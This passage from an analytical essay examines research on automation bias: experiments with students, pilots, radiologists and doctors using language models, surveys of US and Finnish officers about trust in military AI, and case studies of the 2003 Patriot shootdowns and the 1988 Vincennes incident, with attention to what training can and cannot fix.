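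None of the measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6. A plausible reason is that a wrong instruction appears on the screen and can remind a person who has heard the warning to check the gauges. When the aid misses an event, there is no reminder, and the person has to keep scanning while busy with the joystick. The drone analyst faces the equivalent problem when the software fails to draw a box around a launcher.

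Skitka does not report whether the warned crews also ignored more of the aid's correct instructions. They had little reason to, because they could check any instruction against the gauges or map. They therefore probably got better at telling correct instructions from incorrect ones. An analyst looking at a blurred vehicle has no gauge that is always right, so the same warning might only make them reject more marks, both correct and incorrect.

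A third experiment suggests why people follow wrong instructions. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. The experimenters varied the stated reliability of each source and asked the students which engine they would shut down. The students generally went with the more reliable source and showed no preference for the computer on average. Skitka infers that people in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges, rather than weighing them and dismissing them. If so, a course would help more by teaching where and when to look than by teaching facts about algorithms.

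#### Pilots, and a pessimistic review

Professional pilots made similar errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made pilots accountable for their performance in a flight simulation, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them so, checked the automation more. The researchers found this only in a retrospective analysis, and careful pilots may both check more and feel more responsible. Telling officers that they remain accountable for a machine-supported decision might not make them feel accountable.

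A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. It also concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, which means monitoring a system too little. Complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for people's attention, as they do in most command posts.

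Skitka's best-instructed group still followed 2.59 out of 6 wrong instructions, so instruction did not prevent the errors, although the result was much better than 3.84. An air-defence commander would also want to know how long the improvement lasts, which the experiment did not test because the students flew immediately after hearing the warning.

### Letting trainees meet the failures

Experiencing a failure might work better than hearing about one. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process while handling several tasks at once. An automated aid raised an alarm when something went wrong and diagnosed the fault. During training, some participants experienced the aid missing faults, while the others were only told that it might fail.

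Participants who had experienced the misses monitored the process more carefully afterwards and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and made about as many commission errors. They had learned that the alarm could fail to sound, but not to doubt the aid in general.

This is close to the reverse of Skitka's result, where a verbal warning reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The tasks differed, and with only 24 people Bahner and colleagues could have missed a modest effect on commission errors. Still, the two experiments suggest that a course needs to cover each kind of failure separately. Showing analysts launchers that the software missed may get them to search the unmarked parts of an image. To get them to question the software's boxes, the instructor would probably also have to show them some that it had mistakenly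 drawn round farm trucks.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a similar fault-finding task. They varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether this was their first or second failure. They report that bad experiences with the aid had the stronger effects. That is encouraging for training, since an instructor can arrange a bad experience in an afternoon, but the same experience could also produce algorithm aversion.

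### When the machine is nearly always right

Trainees are unlikely to encounter failures by chance if the system is reliable. If a system is wrong once in 200 outputs and a trainee practises on 100, the chance of seeing no errors is about 61% (0.995^100), so most of the class would finish without seeing the system fail.

People also check reliable systems less. Lyell and Coiera found that consistently accurate automation produces more bias errors, and other work supports this. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a questionnaire paper, complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, especially when users get no explanation of what the system is doing. In one experiment it summarises, people detected more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the job by hand. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of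 medical advice from language models, raises the same concern about current AI, that errors are more likely to go unnoticed as answers become more accurate.

A more accurate system can be safer even if its operators catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one system makes 10 errors in 100 outputs and its operators catch 70% of them, so 3 get through. A better system makes 1 error in 100, and its operators, who have relaxed, catch only 20%, so an average of 0.8 get through. But if the better system moves from desert to snow and starts making 10 errors in 100 too, 8 will get through if its operators still catch only 20%.

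A study of radiologists gives an idea of how much people's accuracy can fall when AI suggestions are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the following figures.

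| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every radiologist saw the 10 correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much of the fall those suggestions caused. But instructors often introduce a new tool in a similar way, by demonstrating it on examples where it works. An instructor who wants trainees to keep checking the tool could include a failure among the first few examples.

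The experiment also supports teaching the job itself. The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, and experience helped only when the suggestions were wrong. A 2025 radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a similar pattern. Wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points among students and by 4.8 among all participants, while correct feedback raised it by about 13 points for both. Neither study included any teaching, and experienced radiologists differ from beginners in more than knowledge. Still, the pattern fits the suspicion that West Point's cadets resisted wrong advice because they could recognise the aircraft.

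### Doctors with twenty hours of AI training

The newest trials involve doctors who use language models and have taken a much longer course than most soldiers will get. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial to measure automation bias among doctors using ChatGPT. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, more than 25 times the length of the Marine Corps's basic course. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

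Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations.

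*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20.

The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, including the three where both groups had the same sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole gap came from the other three, and the second group must have got only about 62% of those right.

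Twenty hours of training did not stop doctors from following bad advice, even though they had plenty of time and did not have to use the machine. But the trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every doctor in it had taken the course, and untrained doctors might have done just as badly or much worse.

Trained doctors can also underuse good advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 doctors in Pakistan received AI training, and the researchers then gave half of them access to a language model. Those with the model scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so those doctors must have rejected some of its correct answers or asked it worse questions than the researchers did.

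The abstract presents this result as evidence of a critical need for AI education. The trial cannot support that, since both groups had the education and differed only in access to the model. Comparing it with a trial by Goh and colleagues cannot settle whether the education made a difference either. In that trial, as summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. But the two trials used different doctors and were not designed to be compared, so the training is only one possible reason for the different results.

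#### Adding a warning light

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested two additions to training. In it, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case. The light's colour depended on the average accuracy rating that three language models from different families gave the recommendation. Doctors with these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those with training alone (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

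The researchers call the light a nudge, but it also supplies new information about the particular case, as the second sensor does in the Patriot example. Training alone cannot do that. The trial gave doctors the light and the accuracy figure together, so it cannot separate their effects.

The errors may also have been easy for the light to detect, because the researchers had planted them by hand and the three other models had no particular reason to share them. Language models learn from much of the same text, so when one makes a mistake of its own, the others might well agree with it, turning the light green.

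A change of procedure can help too. Xu, a researcher quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, found that people, including doctors, deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. Instructors can teach people to form their own view first, but a screen that withholds the recommendation until they have done so does not depend on their remembering to.

### Explaining how the system works

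Many courses are based on the idea that people who understand a system will rely on it more sensibly. Few experiments isolate the effect of teaching that understanding. More experiments test the narrower effect of displaying an explanation with each recommendation, and the results are not encouraging.

Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with advice from an AI model, sometimes with a visual explanation. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, reports the results. Clinicians made the right diagnosis 73.0% of the time without AI. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The roughly 2 points that explanations recovered could easily be chance.

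A language model's citations are another form of explanation, and checking them is a natural skill to teach. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions, saw a model's answer with its citations, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether each cited source supported the model's answer. The researchers then looked at cases where doctor and model had disagreed. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, using the formulas for discernment and readiness to accept.

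| The doctor's view of the sources | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source supported the answer | 34% | 8% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| At least one source supported it | 77% | 65% | 0.35 | −0.56 |

Doctors were much more willing to accept advice when it came with a supporting source, and they were worse at telling right advice from wrong. The researchers did not assign support at random, so the supported answers may have been more convincing in other ways. But the result is what one would expect if the model tends to select sources that agree with its answer. A doctor who reads such a source has tried to check the answer but learned little about whether it is right, like an operator who confirms a radar alarm on another display of the same track. A course should therefore teach people to look for evidence that the machine did not choose.

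### From the clinic to a military post

The failure to check automated systems is the finding that carries over best. It appears in students using a joystick, and it probably explains some of the errors of pilots and doctors too. Soldiers have no obvious protection from it. They are often busier than the people in these experiments, and researchers find complacency when workload is heavy.

The remedies carry over less well, because each depended on something the trainee could check. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right. Doctors had a full written case and years of medical training, and those in the Pakistani trials had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. The analyst with the marked vehicle may have a single blurred image and fifteen seconds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that people defer to a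 machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. If that holds outside medicine, the same lesson will achieve less at posts where checking is difficult, which are where commanders most want it to work.

The experiments also had higher error rates than a reliable system would. The researchers made half of the recommendations wrong in the faulty-advice trials, and 12 of 40 in the mammogram study. They needed frequent errors because an experiment with one per thousand outputs would take weeks to produce any results. But people who see an error every few minutes may become suspicious during the test. Operators of a reliable system may go months without seeing one, so they could perform worse than the trials suggest. The participants also did not face an enemy trying to make the machine fail.

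Neither Skitka nor Bogart and colleagues retested participants months later, so their results don't show how much people forget. A Marine who finishes the basic course in 2026 never has to repeat it, and the software may change several times before the Marine has to doubt one of its outputs.

An armed force could fill many of these gaps with one trial at an operational school. It could randomly assign students to the ordinary course alone, or to the course with a warning about automation bias, practice with planted failures, or both. All four groups would then work on their own system at normal speed, with a realistic mix of right outputs, wrong outputs and missed targets, and again six months later.

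## Surveys: what officers and cadets say they would trust

None of the teaching experiments involved senior officers, who help decide which systems an armed force adopts and how its units use them. Researchers have surveyed such officers instead. The officers' answers can concern support, trust or reliance, which are easy to confuse. People support a system if they want their armed force to adopt it, trust it if they believe it will perform as expected, and rely on it when they act on its output.

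An officer's support for a system, trust in it and use of it can differ. A colonel might support buying the vehicle-marking software because the enemy has something similar, distrust it over snow, and still forward almost every mark on a busy night because there is no time to check. Surveys can measure the colonel's support and trust, but commission and omission errors depend on how the colonel uses the software.

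### Nine features, varied at random

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in AI. The services draw their future generals and admirals from these colleges' students. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes the results. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to his earlier article for West Point's Modern War Institute. Each officer rated nine imaginary systems, which produced over 800 ratings.

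Lushenko used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge whole systems whose features vary at random. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Nine features varied:

- whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes, intelligence collection or protection
- its precision
- how much control people kept
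- how many civilians died
- how many soldiers it saved
- how much it contributed to the mission
- whether American rules, international rules or none governed it
- which other country had adopted it

One officer might read about a precise, fully autonomous system that killed almost nobody, and then about a less precise one under partial human control that killed hundreds. Comparing those two ratings can't show which feature mattered. But because the features are combined at random, the fully autonomous systems are, on average, about as precise and as deadly as the others. Across all the ratings, on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59 and systems under shared control averaged 0.68, so the estimated effect of full autonomy is −0.09.

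| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared by person and machine | −0.09 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection | Strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

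Civilian deaths have by far the largest effect, about 1.2 points on the officers' five-point scale. One officer distrusted any system that would kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many Americans. The risk of heavy collateral damage also put off the Israeli personnel in the targeting experiments.

This effect is probably not about trust. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one thinks it will reliably perform as expected. But his respondents already knew the outcome, since the description included the number of dead, while real operators have to decide before they know who will die. A system could also kill 1,000 civilians and still perform as expected, so an officer who gave it a low rating may have thought it was wrong to use, not that it was unreliable.

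The effect of precision is more useful for judging oversight. Officers trusted accurate systems more, as calibrated trust requires, and one officer wanted precision above 95% for strikes where no human could be held accountable. But the survey listed each system's precision. The analyst looking at a vehicle marked 0.87 often has no such figure, or has one from tests over different terrain.

Systems under American rules scored almost the same as those under international ones (0.66 and 0.67), a difference that was not statistically significant, although Lushenko emphasises international regulation. Having some rules seems to have mattered more than who wrote them. Neither the platform nor other countries' use of the technology had a clear effect.

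The survey's scenario described Army forces using a technology in battle, so for now the results are better evidence about trust in battlefield systems than about trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war. The published article presents them as evidence about strategic decisions, while the Modern War Institute article presented the same survey as evidence about trust on the battlefield. Lushenko argues that officers probably apply similar considerations at every level, and suggests that researchers who disagree could repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios.

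### Human control as a reason to trust

Officers trusted systems under shared control more than manually operated ones, and they trusted fully autonomous systems least. Their trust fell further when full autonomy was combined with strikes. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision".

This preference fits the official policies that require human judgement over the use of force. But the survey described only how control was divided, not whether the person had the time or information to check the system's output. Shared control raised trust by 0.09 compared with full autonomy, nearly as much as moving from moderate to maximum precision. If officers respond to real systems in the same way, adding a person who approves every mark could make them trust the system more, even if that person never catches an error.

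Lushenko argues that his findings contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. The survey can't establish that, because no respondent received advice from a machine. Skitka's students also doubted their automated aid, but they followed most of its wrong instructions.

### Supporting what they do not trust

In the same month, Lushenko ran a separate experiment at the two colleges, which he describes in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He randomly assigned officers to five groups. Four groups each read about a technology that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth read a baseline description that specified neither. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for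 it from one to five.

Trust and support were lowest for strategic decisions under machine oversight, with trust 18.8% below the baseline and support 18.3% below. For strategic decisions under human oversight, trust was 10.5% below the baseline.

Officers, however, supported battlefield decisions under machine oversight more than any of the other three types, and significantly more than they trusted them. Lushenko calls this type "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body, because the machine directs the people. Officers' support for it is hard to reconcile with his conclusion elsewhere in the article that they consistently prefer human control.

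Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare they dislike. On a 2024 podcast with the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, he went further, saying that senior officers had been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust". This is plausible in a hierarchy whose leaders describe AI as decisive, but comparing the two ratings does not show why they differ.

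The officers may also have supported buying an unproven system to test it, or because they thought doing without it was riskier. Support without trust could then be healthy, provided that the system's users still check its output. It becomes dangerous if a commander who doubts a system sends it to units anyway and lets them assume that somebody has verified it.

Officers who thought the United States had to adopt AI because other countries were adopting it also tended to trust it more. But in the conjoint survey, telling officers which country had adopted a system made no clear difference. The first result is a correlation, and general enthusiasm for AI could explain both attitudes. The second is better evidence about cause, at least for the information officers received, because that information was varied at random.

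The surveys also differ on how much officers trust AI overall. Lushenko describes the officers in the five-group experiment as generally distrustful, but in the conjoint survey, even fully autonomous systems scored above the midpoint of the scale. The two surveys described different systems in different detail, so average levels of trust are hard to interpret without knowing what the officers were told about the systems.

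### Education and trust

In the five-group experiment, officers with more education trusted AI less. Lushenko thinks greater or more specialised knowledge may raise doubts about AI. But a higher degree is not AI training, and a colonel with a doctorate in history may know less about machine learning than a captain who writes software. Lushenko did not assign education at random, so other differences between the officers could also explain the result.

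Lower trust is not necessarily better. More education may have helped the officers if they doubted unreliable systems, but it may have made them averse to good advice if they doubted every system equally. The survey used imaginary technologies with no record of right and wrong outputs, so there was no correct level of trust to compare with theirs.

Lushenko describes three ways American military colleges teach data literacy and AI. Some colleges cover the subject in a single lesson, some offer electives that a few officers choose, and some, including the Army War College, spread it across many courses. He would prefer officers to learn the basics before they are commissioned, apply them in mid-career, and study the wider issues at war college. He says it is unclear how well the existing programmes educate officers.

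In his conclusions, he also tends to treat distrust as something to overcome. The 2026 article recommends aligning doctrine and policy with service members' attitudes because this "promises to engender more trust". On the podcast, Henschke made a necessary distinction between whether people trust a system and whether it deserves their trust. He wanted military education to teach people when to question an AI's commands and when to follow them, and thought the way armed forces came to teach the laws of war could be a model.

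### Cadets who accept more errors

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. Nearly 500 completed it, giving over 4,000 ratings. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

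The cadets may have made a reasonable trade-off, since a system with more false alarms can still be worth using if it also finds more real targets. But whether the trade-off is reasonable depends on the base rate, and the survey did not cover whether the cadets understood this. Someone who has never had to investigate a false mark may also underestimate the work involved.

In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and Sparrow questioned the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. According to Lushenko's later summary, respondents did not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely, and their trust also depended on whether the use of AI complied with domestic and international law. So the higher trust in the conjoint survey does not mean that young people will accept any system.

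On the podcast, Lushenko said the research showed that cadets "can be trained to trust and support" minotaur warfare about as much as they already trusted AI for strategic decisions. Even if training could do this, that level of trust would be an odd target, because nothing shows that it is the right one. Sparrow warned against deferring to young people just because they grew up with digital technology. He said they may understand it better, or they may be so used to it that they no longer notice its faults.

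### Finnish officers and the AI-made map

*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* (Turunen and Keinonen, 2026) reports on surveys of students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. The surveys received 134 responses, a response rate of 69%. The students came from every branch of the Finnish Defence Forces and from the Border Guard, and most added written comments.

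On the one question that came close to asking about reliance, officers rated how far they agreed that they "could directly rely on" an AI-made common operational picture (a shared display of where forces are and what they are doing). Many would rely on it only if it had been tested enough, had proved reliable in practice, and worked in a way they could understand. Others thought AI might make fewer mistakes than one person but still wanted a human to interpret the picture.

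These conditions are sensible, and the first two resemble what the American officers and the West Point cadets responded to. But the Finns were predicting their own behaviour. An officer who says they would insist on a tested system may not ask for the test results during an exercise, especially if everyone else in the headquarters is already using the system.

The 2025 students were noticeably more opposed to limiting AI to routine data collection and monitoring. Most thought the armed forces should use it as widely as possible, and some argued that restrictions would give the adversary an advantage. The two surveys covered different classes, and both the technology and the war in Ukraine had changed between them, so the difference in answers is not evidence of what the course taught. In answering, the officers also had to assume that no legal obstacle existed and that other NATO members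 had approved similar uses, which removed two likely reasons for caution.

Turunen and Keinonen write that the American study and an earlier Australian one both found that officers trusted a system more as they understood how it works. They cite Lushenko's 2023 article, but it associated education with lower trust. Both findings could be true, since knowing how one system works may reassure people while a broader education makes them more doubtful. Lushenko cites research on British officers as a sign that his results may apply in other countries, but this is only weak support because that research was about human augmentation, or technologies that enhance people's own abilities.

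### What a rise in trust could mean

A school could ask students before and after a course how much they trust a system, but if the average rose from, say, 3.0 to 3.6 out of 5, the school would not know whether the rise was good.

| Class | Right advice accepted, before and after | Wrong advice accepted, before and after | d′, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% → 85% | 20% → 20% | 1.1 → 1.9 |
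| Second | 85% → 95% | 20% → 60% | 1.9 → 1.4 |

The first class had been rejecting a lot of good advice, and the course corrected much of this without making the students accept more bad advice. The second class was already using the system well, and the course led its students to rely on the system too much. The trust questionnaire gives the same result for both classes, and only a test using advice already known to be right or wrong shows the difference.

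People with similar stated trust can behave very differently, as the West Point cadets and the public did in the aircraft experiment.

Surveys are better at showing what information might change officers' minds. The Americans gave weight to precision and many of the Finns to testing, so an armed force could display a system's test results beside its output. But results from desert tests could lead an analyst working over snow to trust the system more when they should trust it less.

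## Case studies: Patriot, Aegis and the training of their crews

Accident investigators have studied crews who had about a minute to decide whether to fire real missiles. Unlike officers filling in a survey, these crews could not take their time, and people could die if they trusted the wrong system. Some of the fullest accounts concern two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis.

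Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where the risk of mistaking one object for another was lower.

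When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which flew too fast for people to control every step of an engagement. Hawley writes that the Army became complacent after the war, relied more on automatic mode, and reduced its crews' training and experience.

### Two friendly aircraft

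#### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew queried it through Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft automatically answer a signal with a code, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

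The crew had followed the rules for self-defence, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met these criteria as it came in to land. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

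The crew also lacked information. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. They did not have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Their equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form, was working, but the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit.

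The computer had already used the lack of a reply to the IFF query in classifying the track, so anyone who took the silence as confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice. The silence was also weak evidence because, according to the Defense Science Board, Mode 4 performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. If missiles never reply and 1% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, silence is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If 20% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, it is only five times as likely.

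#### The F-18

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by adding a human check. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look and returned a launcher to ready. Hawley describes how this led to the second shootdown, in April:

1. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
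2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for an engagement.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the place where the missile should have been. There was no missile, but there was a US Navy F-18, which it destroyed. The pilot died.

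The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The director needed to know that "ready" now meant "fire", which a course on how classifiers make mistakes would not have taught. Commanders had introduced the arrangement during the war, so crews had little time to practise it.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

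The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so the American forces, which had relied on Patriot too much only weeks earlier, could now hardly use it. Luckily, no more missiles came.

### Which causes training could reach

The Defense Science Board warns that investigators often have too little data to establish exactly what went wrong in such incidents. But the known problems varied, and training operators could have fixed only some of them.

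| Problem | Tornado | F-18 | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | A descending aircraft met broad criteria for a missile | Interference looked like a ballistic missile | Better software, and practice with false alarms |
| Operating mode | The crew acted on the computer's classification | A launcher fired as soon as it was ready | Clearer controls, and practice with each mode |
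| Missing information | Poor communications, no Mode 1 codes, faulty IFF on the aircraft | A false track, with no missile behind it | Working equipment and a second source |
| Command climate | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | The same | Commanders who expect crews to question it |

In the Tornado case, the British summary describes a decision by the crew to launch rather than automatic firing, so a person could have refused. The crew's training had covered threats in general but had not focused on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. It taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. In signal detection terms, the Army had made its crews more willing to accept Patriot's reports but had done little to improve their ability to tell correct reports from false ones, although nobody measured either effect.

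### What the crews needed to learn

Hawley wants crews to start by accepting that the system makes mistakes, then build trust through experience as they learn when they can rely on it and when they need to check it more closely. This is close to calibrated trust. Hawley still wants a high level of automation during a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm people who insisted on approving each shot.

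Crews also need to know how the software's rules lead it to act. Hawley says they learn this from hands-on practice with "tough cases" that stretch their skills. Before the 2003 war, the Army focused on certifying people to join a unit's crew rotation and judged them by whether they followed set procedures correctly. Its own board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills". Operators who have practised only standard cases tend to fail in unusual ones, where the software is also least reliable. The operator and the software are then likely to fail together, so the operator is a weak safeguard.

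Hawley says Army training is shorter than research on expertise suggests is needed for a job this complex, though he gives no figure for how long it takes to become competent. A longer course would not fix the other problem he describes, which is that soldiers move to other posts before they become truly proficient.

He is also unsure whether any amount of training is enough. Once most of the work is automated, the operator must watch for long periods when nothing happens and then take over at once. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Simulators help operators keep up their skills, but instructors struggle to reproduce the extreme situations where those skills matter most.

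#### What the Army changed

After the war, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong and added more oversight to its engagement decisions. Instructors began using incidents like those of 2003 in training. They also taught operators how to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications, which is much closer to oversight training than a general lesson on AI is.

These changes were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017, but they were mostly additions to the old courses. The Army had not made training substantially longer, and soldiers still rotated out of the job too soon. Crews made similar mistakes during tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley does not give the number of tests or errors, so we cannot tell whether the new training had made errors less common. The Air Force still had to authorise any Patriot shot.

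### The Navy's approach with Aegis

Aegis is a warship combat system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can guide interceptors to them. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy used similar technology differently. They describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy towards the human. The table combines their comparison with Hawley's account of Patriot.

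| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of automation | Automatic mode is mostly all or nothing | Crews can separately automate IFF queries, identification, the removal of false tracks, and firing |
| Doctrine | A 2002 manual makes automatic engagement the default | A 1991 manual warns that IFF may malfunction and tells crews to seek help from other units |
| Practice | Drills in set procedures before 2003 | Several sailors work on identifying a track, even in an automatic mode |
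| Certification | Focused on getting crews into the rotation | Sailors must be qualified, but the study does not describe the standard |

The comparison is good evidence that a service can choose how much to rely on a machine, but it can't isolate the effect of training, because the machines also differed. An Aegis crew could automate one task and keep another, while Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene. In addition, Patriot's main job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave little time for discussion.

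The 1991 manual is weaker evidence of the Navy's caution than it first appears. Under its rules, a crew that is short of time and has received no correct IFF reply "must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Patriot crew made much the same assumption about the Tornado. The manual also dates from three years after the worst Aegis accident, so it may reflect lessons from that accident and does not show how the crew involved had trained.

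### The Vincennes and the climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus carrying 290 people to Dubai. The plane had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The ship recorded both the sensor data and the crew's use of their consoles, so the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare what the system showed with what the crew believed.

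| Time | The aircraft, according to the data | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet | Detect it and treat it as "unidentified assumed hostile" |
| About 06:50 | Climbing towards the ship | Pick up a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters and label it an F-14 |
| About 06:51 | 28 miles away | Tell headquarters they will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
| About 06:52 | Passing 10,000 feet, still climbing | Hold fire at 20 miles |
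| Just after 06:53:45 | Within 15 miles, still climbing | Report that it is descending |
| 06:54:05 | Above 13,000 feet, still climbing | The captain turns the firing key |

Two missiles hit the airliner less than 40 seconds later and killed everyone on board.

#### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

The Navy-led investigation supports only part of Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as a civilian one climbing after take-off. Aegis did show the aircraft climbing and picked up the code that the Bandar Abbas tower had assigned to the flight, but it did not identify the aircraft as civilian. The identification in the system, "F-14", came from the crew. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to recognise a type of aircraft, which was a matter for human judgement.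 He added that a military attacker could have used the same kind of code as an airliner.

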